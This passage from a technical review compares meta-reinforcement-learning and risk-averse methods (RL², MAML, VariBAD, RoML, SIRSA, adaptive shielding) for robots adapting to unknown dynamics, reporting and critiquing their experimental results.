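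Duan and colleagues compared RL² with both shortcuts in random environments with ten states and five actions. Each episode lasted ten steps, and the table gives the average total reward:

| Episodes in the environment | Single best estimate | Posterior sampling | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 134.8 | 138.1 | 156.2 |
| 50 | 769.3 | 904.4 | 936.1 |
| 100 | 1,578.5 | 1,939.5 | 1,913.7 |

RL² had its largest relative lead over posterior sampling when data were scarcest, at ten episodes. Those episodes provide 100 transitions, while the transition probabilities alone have 450 unknown parameters. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well because it learned to stop exploring sooner and use the data it had.

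A Bayes-optimal policy would have the highest expected reward in every row, so the result for 100 episodes shows that training had not fully succeeded. RL² also fell short in a test with 50 options and 500 choices, earning 438.9 compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a method that is close to Bayes-optimal in this problem. The same network matched the Gittins index after learning to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than the network's capacity.

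### Adapting the weights, or learning the belief

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method known as MAML that adapts the weights themselves. Let J(θ, c) be the expected return in context c of a policy with weights θ. In a new environment, the agent runs several episodes with its initial weights and uses them to estimate a gradient step of size η:

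θ′ = θ + η ∇J(θ, c).

Training optimizes the initial weights θ to maximize the average of J(θ′, c), the return after this step. The initial policy can be mediocre if it improves quickly. In the locomotion experiments, each gradient step used 20 or 40 episodes of 200 time steps. Any further step needs new episodes because the gradient must be estimated from the current policy's behavior. An advantage is that the agent can continue with ordinary gradient steps if the first few are not enough.

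VariBAD keeps the recurrent network but trains it to represent a belief. An encoder reads the history and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of a latent vector m. The policy receives both, along with the state, so it can behave differently when the belief is uncertain. Rapid Motor Adaptation gives its policy only a single estimate and, unlike VariBAD, needs the simulator's true parameters for training.

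During training, a second network, the decoder, tries to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial from m. If qₜ is the encoder's belief at step t, the training objective for the belief is to maximize

E[ log p(trial | m) ] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁), with m drawn from qₜ.

The first term favours beliefs that lead to accurate predictions, including predictions of steps the agent has not yet taken. The second discourages changes in the belief that do not improve those predictions. At deployment the agent does not use the decoder, and all the weights stay fixed.

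Zintgraf and colleagues tested these methods on four simulated locomotion tasks. Three varied the direction or speed the robot had to run, and one varied the physical parameters of a walker. Only RL² and VariBAD adapted within the first episode, and VariBAD came close to the oracle policy. RL² did worse than VariBAD on one task and learned more slowly and less stably. PEARL, a method similar to posterior sampling, performed well only from the third episode, and two methods derived from MAML also needed much more experience.

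| Method | What training produces | What changes at deployment | Experience needed to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Weights of a recurrent policy | Hidden state, at every step | Part of one episode |
| MAML | Initial weights of a policy | Weights, by gradient steps | 20 or 40 episodes per step |
| VariBAD | Encoder and policy | Mean and spread of the belief, at every step | Part of one episode |

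The results for RL² and VariBAD come from fairly easy identification problems. For instance, an agent that doesn't know whether to run forwards or backwards can probably infer the direction from its first few rewards.

### When there is no second episode

An agent that adapts only between episodes has to get through the earlier ones without adapting. If MAML's initial policy falls in 5% of episodes, there is a 64% chance of at least one fall in the 20 episodes before the first update. Posterior sampling has a similar problem. A drone with a worn battery would have a 70% chance of taking the short route on its first flight, and a 97% chance of taking it at least once in its first three flights.

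Adapting within an episode avoids this delay, but the policy can still learn to accept too much or too little risk of failure. Suppose the drone will make ten flights with the same battery, and a worn battery always fails on the short route. If someone retrieves the drone after a failure, trying the short route also tests the battery. The attempt has a 0.3 probability of wasting one flight worth 25, an expected loss of 7.5, so a separate test is worthwhile only if it loses less than that. If the first failure destroys the drone, all ten flights are at risk, and a separate test is worthwhile up to a loss of 75.

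If the simulator resets the drone after every crash, the policy learns that a test that lowers its reward by 10 is not worth running. This is a serious mistake for a drone that can't be replaced after a crash. Designers can correct it by ending the whole trial at the first failure, so that the policy also loses the reward from all later episodes.

### What memory cannot add

A meta-learned policy cannot distinguish two contexts that produce identical histories. Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor at every step, so their relative odds never change. If dry and icy floors would produce the same history so far, an agent trained on 99 dry floors for every icy one will still put the odds of a dry floor at 99 to 1. Those odds come entirely from the training distribution, because the agent has no evidence about which floor it is on.

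Saligrama's bound also applies to meta-learned policies, because it covers every safe policy, however it was trained. A meta-learned controller for the device with limited thermal headroom would also have to keep almost every healthy device at low power.

Meta-learning can still improve how an agent gathers and uses evidence. The balancing robot could learn to vary its gain early in an episode, while the tilt is small, because this distinguishes the slow system from the fast one. The results for ten episodes also show that a trained policy can act well with far too little data to identify the whole environment.

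These advantages depend on the training distribution. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that in environments outside it, the encoder will update its belief incorrectly and the policy will be unable to interpret an unfamiliar belief. They suggest monitoring the decoder's prediction errors as a warning, although those errors might not reveal an environment such as the slope.

### Rare and difficult environments

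Even a Bayes-optimal policy maximizes only the average return across contexts, so ordinary meta-learning will produce a policy that falls in a few rare contexts if walking faster raises the return enough in the others.

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, describe these meta-learned agents as neutral to both risk and ambiguity. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between a certain payoff of 0 and a fair bet on +1 or −1. An ambiguity-neutral agent is also indifferent when it doesn't know the odds, as long as its prior is symmetric. Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the training to remove this neutrality. To make agents sensitive to risk, they used a training environment that anticipated the agent's choices and helped or hindered them. To make agents sensitive to ambiguity, they had the agent learn from an ensemble whose members disagreed in unfamiliar situations.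 Both changes worked in small decision problems.

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, point out that training for average performance across tasks can leave performance on rare or difficult tasks arbitrarily poor. Their version of MAML instead minimizes the loss on the worst training task. It improved on ordinary MAML in regression and image classification experiments, but they did not test it on reinforcement learning.

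*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) applied a less extreme objective to reinforcement learning. The objective to maximize is the CVaR of J(π, c) over contexts, which is the average return in the worst fraction α of contexts. Within each context, J still averages over random outcomes.

This choice removes a technical problem. Policy-gradient algorithms usually subtract a critic's prediction, b, from each return to make the gradient estimate less noisy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, CVaR concerns the worst episodes, and a change in the policy also changes how probable those episodes are. Subtracting a critic's prediction then biases the gradient, sometimes so badly that it points in the opposite direction. A policy cannot change how often each context occurs, however. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the gradient of their objective is

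E[ (R − b) ∇ log π | c is among the worst α of contexts ],

where R is the return and log π the total log-probability of the agent's actions. It is unbiased for any b that does not depend on the policy's weights, so existing meta-learning algorithms can use it with their usual critics.

An unbiased gradient can still be very noisy. At α = 0.05, the simplest version discards 95% of the contexts in each batch, and it failed to learn in every Half-Cheetah environment. Greenberg and colleagues therefore developed Robust Meta RL, or RoML, which draws difficult contexts more often:

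1. Draw a batch of contexts from an adjustable sampling distribution.
2. Run the policy in each context and train on all the results.
3. Find the contexts with the lowest returns, typically the worst 20% of the batch.
4. Shift the sampling distribution towards those contexts, correcting for how often it already oversamples them, and repeat.

The table compares VariBAD with and without this procedure. It gives the average return in the worst 5% of 1,000 test contexts, with standard deviations over 30 training runs. "Body" means that mass, head size and damping all varied.

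| Simulated robot and hidden variation | VariBAD | VariBAD with RoML |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, mass | 1,072 ± 16 | 1,259 ± 19 |
| Half-Cheetah, body | 835 ± 30 | 935 ± 17 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,283 ± 18 | 1,378 ± 20 |
| Half-Cheetah, ten parameters (third set) | 988 ± 13 | 999 ± 20 |
| Ant, body | 1,365 ± 4 | 1,368 ± 4 |

RoML raised the return in the worst contexts in all 18 comparisons, twelve with VariBAD and six with PEARL. The largest gain was 17%, for Half-Cheetah's mass, and the smallest gains, such as those in the last two rows, were less than the variation between runs. Average return also rose slightly in five of the 18.

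In another experiment, the objective changed which route an agent took to a target. It could take a short route over an exposed bridge, which rain of unknown intensity made slippery, or a longer, safer one. VariBAD learned to use the bridge and occasionally fell off, while RoML took the longer route. The agent could apparently find out how slippery the bridge was only by stepping onto it, so RoML avoided the danger without identifying the context.

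RoML requires a designer who knows the distribution of contexts and can choose which to train on. If the sampling distribution has a single peak, it cannot concentrate on both very light and very heavy robots.

### Planning for bad contexts and bad luck

A rare accident in an otherwise ordinary context can have little effect on Greenberg's objective, because J averages it with the successful episodes. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) instead applies CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which accounts for both uncertainty about the context and chance events within it.

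They prove that the opponent in the game behind CVaR can then make both bad contexts and bad luck more likely, as long as together these changes multiply the probability of any sequence of events by no more than 1/α. At α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the opponent could make a worn battery twice as likely and a rare, strong headwind ten times as likely. The planning algorithm searches a tree of moves by both sides and updates the belief along each branch.

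A betting game shows why the belief matters. The player starts with 10 units and can bet six times, but does not know the probability of winning. The prior over that probability has a mean of 10/11 and puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. A planner that replaces the prior with its mean calculates the chance of six straight losses as about one in 1.8 million. The chance under the full prior is 1.9%, because a player who keeps losing is probably in a game with a low probability of winning.

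| Planner | Average in the worst 3% of games | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|
| Rigter and colleagues, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Averaged model, α = 0.03 | 0.00 | 15.72 |
| Maximizes expected return | 0.00 | 59.36 |

With such a small α, the risk-averse planner protected its initial 10 units by hardly betting at all, which lowered its average return by almost 50 units.

The other test was a navigation task with unknown travel times on four types of road. In the worst 3% of episodes, Rigter and colleagues' planner had an average return of 23.5, compared with 5.6 for the planner that maximized expected return. A policy-gradient method did slightly better, at 23.9, but did much worse than their planner when both optimized for the worst 20%. Their planner needed about four minutes of computation for an episode of at most ten decisions, so it is far too slow to control a walking robot.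 It also has to calculate the belief at each point in the search tree, which rules out complex priors.

### Predicting which environments will be difficult

Robust training often spends much of its time identifying difficult contexts. In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict difficulty from earlier results. The network scores a large pool of candidate contexts, giving extra weight to those with uncertain predictions, and the policy trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

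On simulated running, walking and reaching tasks with MAML, this raised returns in the worst 10% of contexts by more than 20% over ordinary training. On one task, a method that ran the policy in twice as many contexts and kept the harder half took 35% longer than ordinary training. Prediction avoided this extra time. Wang and colleagues also compared their method with RoML, using PEARL on Half-Cheetah with varying mass. Their method did better in the worst 5% of contexts and had an average return about 10% higher. No independent group has yet confirmed these comparisons.

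Training mostly on difficult contexts can lower worst-case returns if some of those contexts are impossible to solve. In a simulated lunar landing task with varying engine strength, two methods that emphasized the worst cases had the lowest returns in the worst 10% of contexts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to frequent training on contexts that no policy could solve. Their own method did best on this measure, partly because it also selects contexts whose difficulty is uncertain. The policies were trained on engine strengths from 4 to 20, and every method struggled in the hardest cases when tested on strengths from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23.

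## Combining identification with caution

VariBAD's policy trains on the same kind of uncertain belief it uses at deployment. The universal policy of 2017 and the base policy of Rapid Motor Adaptation instead trained on exact information about the context. The last of the five conditions for identifying and then acting is that such a policy can cope with errors in its estimates.

### Retraining the policy on its own estimates

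In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) moved the method from a four-legged robot to Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot with ten motorized joints. In simulation, the encoder compressed 147 numbers describing the environment into eight, which the adaptation module then estimated from about two seconds of history. The module's error never became small, probably because the eight numbers cannot be fully determined from the robot's joint movements.

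As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues added a third stage of training, in which they froze the adaptation module and continued reinforcement learning on the base policy, which now received the module's estimates instead of the true latent vector. The 2017 correction had instead retrained the estimator and left the policy unchanged.

| Policy | Average time before a fall (limit 20 s) | Return | Joint jerk |
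|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate kept for the whole episode | 7.1 s | 158.5 | 0.64 |
| Original Rapid Motor Adaptation | 11.4 s | 273.6 | 0.92 |
| Retrained on estimates | 14.0 s | 335.8 | 0.30 |
| Oracle policy | 14.2 s | 340.0 | 0.28 |

Retraining closed 94% of the gap in return between the original method and the oracle policy. It also made the joints move almost as smoothly as the oracle's, which suggests that the original policy had been reacting to noise in the estimates. The figures come from only ten episodes per policy, without margins of error. The retrained policy also had 2,000 more iterations of training, and it was not compared with a policy that spent those iterations training on true latent vectors.

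Retraining did not extend the range of floors Cassie could walk on. In a second, more accurate simulator, both versions stayed upright at a friction coefficient of 0.2, slightly below the training minimum of 0.3. A domain-randomized policy without estimates needed at least 0.3. The real Cassie, running the retrained policy, towed a wheeled load of about 40 kilograms, crossed wet plastic and walked over soft foam, which the training simulator did not include. These hardware tests did not include the original version, so they don't show how much the retraining helped.

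### The same estimate with different uncertainty

Retraining prepares a policy for an estimator's typical error, but the error may be much larger at some times than at others. Suppose a robot drives round the 10-metre bend from the earlier friction example, earning a reward equal to its speed if it holds the bend and zero if it slides off. The estimator outputs a friction coefficient of 0.6 in two equally common situations. On a familiar floor, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. Just after a change of floor, it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

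| Policy | Speed on familiar floor | Speed on new floor | Slides on new floor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact friction | 7.7 m/s | 7.7 m/s | 50% | 3.8 |
| Retrained on estimates | 7.0 m/s | 7.0 m/s | 33% | 5.8 |
| Also receives the range | 7.0 m/s | 5.4 m/s | 0% | 6.2 |

The retrained policy receives 0.6 in both situations, so it must choose one speed for both. A policy that also receives the range can slow down when the floor is new and not otherwise. This policy maximizes the ordinary average reward, yet it never slides, because a slide loses far more reward than slowing down does. Receiving the range can therefore make a policy cautious without any aversion to risk.

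### An uncertainty set that changes during the episode

*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, the source of the obstacle and velocity experiment, gives its policy such a range. The method is called System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation, or SIRSA. At deployment it works as follows:

1. The agent starts with an uncertainty set, described by a centre μ₀ and a width σ₀ for each hidden parameter.
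2. Four neural networks each read the current set and the recent history, and each predicts the context.
3. The mean of the four predictions becomes the new centre, and their standard deviation becomes the new width.
4. The policy receives the state and the new set, and chooses an action.
5. At the next step, the new set takes the place of the old one, and the networks predict again.

Training minimizes the squared error between the networks' predictions and the true context, so the designer must know the context of every training environment. This is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with recordings from real robots.

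Xie and colleagues train the policy with a critic Q(s, a, c) that predicts the return from an action in a given context. The training algorithm draws 50 contexts from the current uncertainty set and keeps the fraction α with the lowest predicted returns (25 contexts at α = 0.5). It then updates the policy to raise the average prediction over those contexts, and this average is an estimate of CVaR. Each prediction assumes that the context stays the same until the end of the episode, so the drone's load cannot be light in the valley and heavy on the slope, as it could in a rectangular model. Training begins with ordinary soft actor-critic and switches to the CVaR objective later.

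### Results in four domains

The four domains were a point mass steering around an obstacle, the eight-motor walking robot Minitaur, the running robot Half-Cheetah, and the arm that inserts a peg into one of two boxes. Minitaur and Half-Cheetah had unknown masses and a leg or joint that randomly ignored some commands, and Half-Cheetah also had unknown joint friction. Xie and colleagues trained ten policies for each method and tested them on 50 contexts drawn from each of 20 new uncertainty sets.

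The table gives the lowest return among the 50 contexts, followed by the mean. "Identification" is the same system without the CVaR objective. "Robust" is a version of EPOpt that receives the initial uncertainty set but does not update it.

| Domain | Identification | Robust | SIRSA | Oracle policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 37.6 / 41.5 | 37.1 / 40.7 | 37.9 / 41.7 | 38.6 / 42.6 |
| Minitaur | 174.0 / 211.8 | 183.1 / 216.7 | 187.8 / 214.3 | 172.2 / 208.0 |
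| Half-Cheetah | 3,774 / 4,393 | 3,806 / 4,477 | 4,146 / 4,872 | 4,246 / 4,851 |
| Peg insertion | 73.7 / 101.3 | 70.6 / 96.9 | 83.4 / 109.5 | 78.2 / 122.0 |

Among the methods that did not receive the true context, SIRSA had the highest worst-case return in every domain, though the differences for the point mass and Minitaur are too small to mean much. The peg insertion scores are only comparable within their own row. An arm that earns 1 per step for 50 steps cannot score above 50, and the published figures exceed that, so they must use some other scale.

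Receiving the initial set clearly helped in peg insertion. Ordinary EPOpt, which trained for the whole range of contexts at once, had a worst-case return of 43.2, while the version that received the set reached 70.6. The same change improved Worst Cases Policy Gradients, another risk-averse method, from 33.8 to 68.3.

### How much comes from risk aversion

The scores for SIRSA and the robust methods are the best of four risk levels, selected by their results. An appendix to *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* gives SIRSA's worst-case return at each level:

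| Domain | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| Minitaur | 169.1 | 167.1 | 149.6 | 187.8 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,742 | 4,126 | 3,583 | 4,146 |
| Peg insertion | 81.1 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 73.5 |

The risk-neutral level, α = 1, did best in Minitaur and Half-Cheetah, so risk aversion cannot explain SIRSA's lead in those two domains. In Half-Cheetah, the return also fell and rose again from one level to the next, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of caution.

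At α = 1, SIRSA and the identification method have nearly the same objective, and they scored almost the same on the point mass and peg tasks. SIRSA's leads over identification in Minitaur and Half-Cheetah are each about one standard error of the difference. SIRSA also had four attempts to identification's one, so chance could account for much of both leads.

Peg insertion gives better evidence that risk aversion helps. The two more cautious levels did better than the two less cautious ones, and α = 0.5 raised the worst-case return by 9.9 over α = 1. One would also expect caution to help here, since the arm has to choose a box before it can learn the peg's size. But the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the experiment needs repeating.

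### Wide sets, changing contexts and wrong priors

Two more tests used Half-Cheetah. In the first, the initial uncertainty set covered the full range of contexts, so it gave no information specific to the current robot. In the second, the simulator drew a new context from the initial set every 50 steps of a 500-step episode. The "averaged actions" method uses no identification and instead draws five contexts from the initial set and averages the actions a policy would take in them. The table gives returns with standard errors over ten training runs.

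| Method | Full range | Context changes every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged actions | 3,619 ± 95 | 4,698 ± 31 |
| Identification | 3,608 ± 468 | 4,277 ± 341 |
| Robust | 3,360 ± 498 | 4,336 ± 247 |
| SIRSA | 4,281 ± 73 | 4,913 ± 65 |
| Oracle policy | 4,203 ± 91 | 4,580 ± 63 |

SIRSA did best in both tests. Its lead over averaged actions grew when the initial set was uninformative, as expected from a method that can narrow the set itself. The identification method can also narrow the set, but its training runs varied far more, as its large standard errors show. SIRSA's main advantage over it in these tests may be more reliable training.

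In Half-Cheetah, ordinary EPOpt scored 1,516 on the full range, the exact set it had trained for. The version that receives the set scored 3,360 on the same range, where the set gave it no extra information. Ordinary EPOpt therefore seems to have trained badly in Half-Cheetah, so comparisons with it there are weak evidence about how much knowing the set helps.

The changing contexts always stayed within the initial set. A third test placed the true context outside the set, at a distance from its edge of 25% to 100% of the set's width parameter. As this distance grew, return fell quickly for the robust methods and averaged actions, but more gradually for SIRSA and identification. Identification therefore seems to make it possible to revise a wrong prior, with or without the CVaR objective. The simulator's equations were still correct in this test, so it does not show how SIRSA would handle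 missing dynamics.

### Why SIRSA can beat the oracle policy

A perfect oracle policy would have the highest expected return in every context, including the worst one. The published oracle is an imperfectly trained neural network. In Minitaur, it had a lower mean return than SIRSA, identification and the robust method, even though all three had less information.

Luck also affects the worst-case score. The score is the lowest of 50 returns, one from each context, and in Minitaur and Half-Cheetah the robot randomly fails to execute commands. An oracle trained to maximize average return can therefore get higher returns than another agent in most episodes and still have a lower worst-case score.

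In peg insertion, the oracle had the higher mean (122.0 against 109.5) but the lower worst case. It may have used the nearer box even for pegs that barely fitted, and sometimes missed. When the context changed every 50 steps, the oracle had a different disadvantage, because it had trained on contexts that lasted the whole episode.

### What the spread of the ensemble measures

SIRSA uses disagreement between its four networks to estimate the remaining uncertainty about the context. This can fail when two contexts produce identical histories. In the earlier example of a robot that carries either nothing or 4 kilograms, all four networks would learn to output about 2 kilograms. Their agreement would make the new uncertainty set very narrow, although the correct standard deviation is 2 kilograms.

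Because the networks are imperfectly trained, they may still disagree enough to be useful, and the peg insertion results suggest that the policy did act with some caution. Increasing the ensemble from four networks to eight or sixteen made little difference in that task. But Xie and colleagues do not report how often the inferred set contained the true context, which would be the direct test. A designer could also train each network to predict a range instead of a single value.

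### Checking each action before it happens

SIRSA's caution is part of the policy, so nothing stops the policy from choosing a dangerous action. In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025) added a separate filter that can replace the action. They also found that knowing the true parameters is not enough for safety. They gave those parameters to six safe reinforcement learning algorithms training a simulated robot called Point. Total violations during training were more than twice as high when the parameters varied between episodes as when they stayed fixed.

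The filter needs a model of the current environment, which comes from a function encoder. This is a set of neural networks g₁, …, gₖ, called basis functions, that remain fixed after training. The prediction for the next state is their weighted sum,

ŝ′ = b₁ g₁(s, a) + … + bₖ gₖ(s, a).

During deployment, a least-squares fit to recent transitions determines the weights b₁, …, bₖ. The policy also receives these weights as input, as a latent estimate of the context. As with a and b in the balancing robot's equation, the fit can separate the weights only if the actions vary enough.

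Before each action, the shield follows these steps:

1. If the robot is too far from any hazard to reach it in one step, the shield lets the policy act freely.
2. Otherwise, it draws several candidate actions from the policy, typically ten.
3. The function encoder predicts the next state for each candidate.
4. The shield calculates the predicted clearance from the hazard and subtracts 2Γ, where Γ is a margin for prediction error. The factor of 2 covers errors in the positions of both the robot and the hazard.
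5. It chooses at random among the highest-scoring candidates with a positive result. If there are none, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

The margin Γ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. With 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate δ of 2%, the basic version sets Γ to the 99th smallest error. A predicted clearance of 10 centimetres passes with 4 centimetres to spare if Γ is 3 centimetres, but fails if Γ is 6 centimetres. An adaptive version also adjusts the threshold as new errors arrive.

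### What the guarantee covers

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run fraction of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where ε is the long-run fraction of steps on which no action passes the check. If a safe action is always available, the bound is δ, or 2% in the experiments. If none passes on 5% of steps, it rises to 6.9%.

The bound still depends on prediction error, even though the margin allows for it, because larger errors widen the margin, so fewer actions pass and ε rises. The theorem does not limit ε in advance, and at ε = 1 the bound is 100%. The proof also assumes that the shield draws enough candidate actions to find one that passes whenever one exists.

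Even the best-case guarantee is weak for a robot that cannot survive a collision. A rate of 2% allows 20 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps, whereas Saligrama's limit applied to the probability of even one violation. The first 100 steps of each episode also run without the margin, because the shield is still collecting errors. A long-run average gives these steps little weight, although they are when the agent has the least information about its environment.

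The shield predicts only one step ahead, so it can allow actions that make a later collision unavoidable. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second with a maximum braking rate of 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. At 20 decisions per second, it covers only half a metre per step, so the shield would allow full speed until long after a collision had become unavoidable. Kwon and colleagues rely on training to discourage such long-term risks, and note that the shield could predict several steps ahead in complex tasks.

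### Violation rates

Training includes a safety term that lowers the value of actions likely to cause later violations. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation near the end of training, within the training range. The baseline, proximal policy optimization with an adjustable penalty for violations, received the true hidden parameters. The full method used ten candidate actions and had to infer the dynamics.

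| Robot and task | Baseline | With safety term | With safety term and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach a goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.86 |
| Point, press a button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.87 |
| Point, push an object | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Point, drive in a circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Car, reach a goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.79 |
| Car, press a button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 3.35 |
| Car, push an object | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
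| Car, drive in a circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 1.01 |

The full method had fewer violations than the baseline in seven of the eight tasks, although several differences were small. It had fewer violations than the safety term alone in only two tasks, so most of the improvement in this comparison seems to come from the changed training objective rather than the shield. Its violation rate was above 2% in five tasks, so the best-case bound did not hold there. With another base algorithm, the full method reduced violations in only four of the eight tasks.

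Drawing more candidates did not consistently help either. Kwon and colleagues attribute this mainly to high prediction errors, which can give an unsafe action a good score. However, the shield checked candidates on only 6% to 23% of steps and added at most about 14% to the running time of an episode.

For environments outside the training range, Kwon and colleagues report violation rates only in plots. They scaled gravity and other physical parameters by factors of 0.25 to 1.75 in training, and by 0.1 to 0.25 or 1.75 to 2.5 in the tests, which also had extra obstacles. In these plots, the full method was among the best in every task at combining high return with few violations. Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm that limits expected violations during training, also had few violations but earned much less reward. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

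Outside the training range, the shield has the advantage of measuring its errors in the current environment, so its margin widens if unfamiliar dynamics make its predictions worse. A wider margin helps only if some action still passes the check. The adjustment-speed shield, by contrast, tightened its limit according to a forecast of how the context would change.

### Failures that remain

Retraining the policy on estimates addresses ordinary estimation error and some of the delay in identification. Cassie's simulator changed the environment every eight seconds, so the policy was trained on outdated as well as inaccurate estimates. The policy was still trained to maximize average return, and it received no measure of how uncertain each estimate was.

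SIRSA addresses slow identification more directly, because the policy receives an uncertainty set from the first step. It is the only one of the three methods designed for contexts that the agent cannot tell apart using its experience, although its networks can agree and so hide this problem. The shield can prevent some unsafe actions that follow from a poor estimate, but not those whose danger appears only several steps later.

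None of the three methods deliberately tests its environment. Xie and colleagues leave open whether seeking information would improve robustness, and no parameter in their experiments requires a planned series of actions to identify. Saligrama's bound also applies to all three methods, as it does to any policy that meets his safety limit.

All three can fail at once when dynamics are missing from training. If they had been trained only on flat floors, SIRSA's networks would agree on the wrong mass on the 5-degree slope, and a retrained policy would never have encountered this error in training. A function encoder would fit steady driving on the slope perfectly, so the shield's margin would shrink towards zero. The shield would then let the robot start braking too late, because it would overestimate how quickly the robot can brake. With 100 stored errors and a failure rate of 2%, the basic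 margin would not widen until the second bad prediction, when the robot was already braking.
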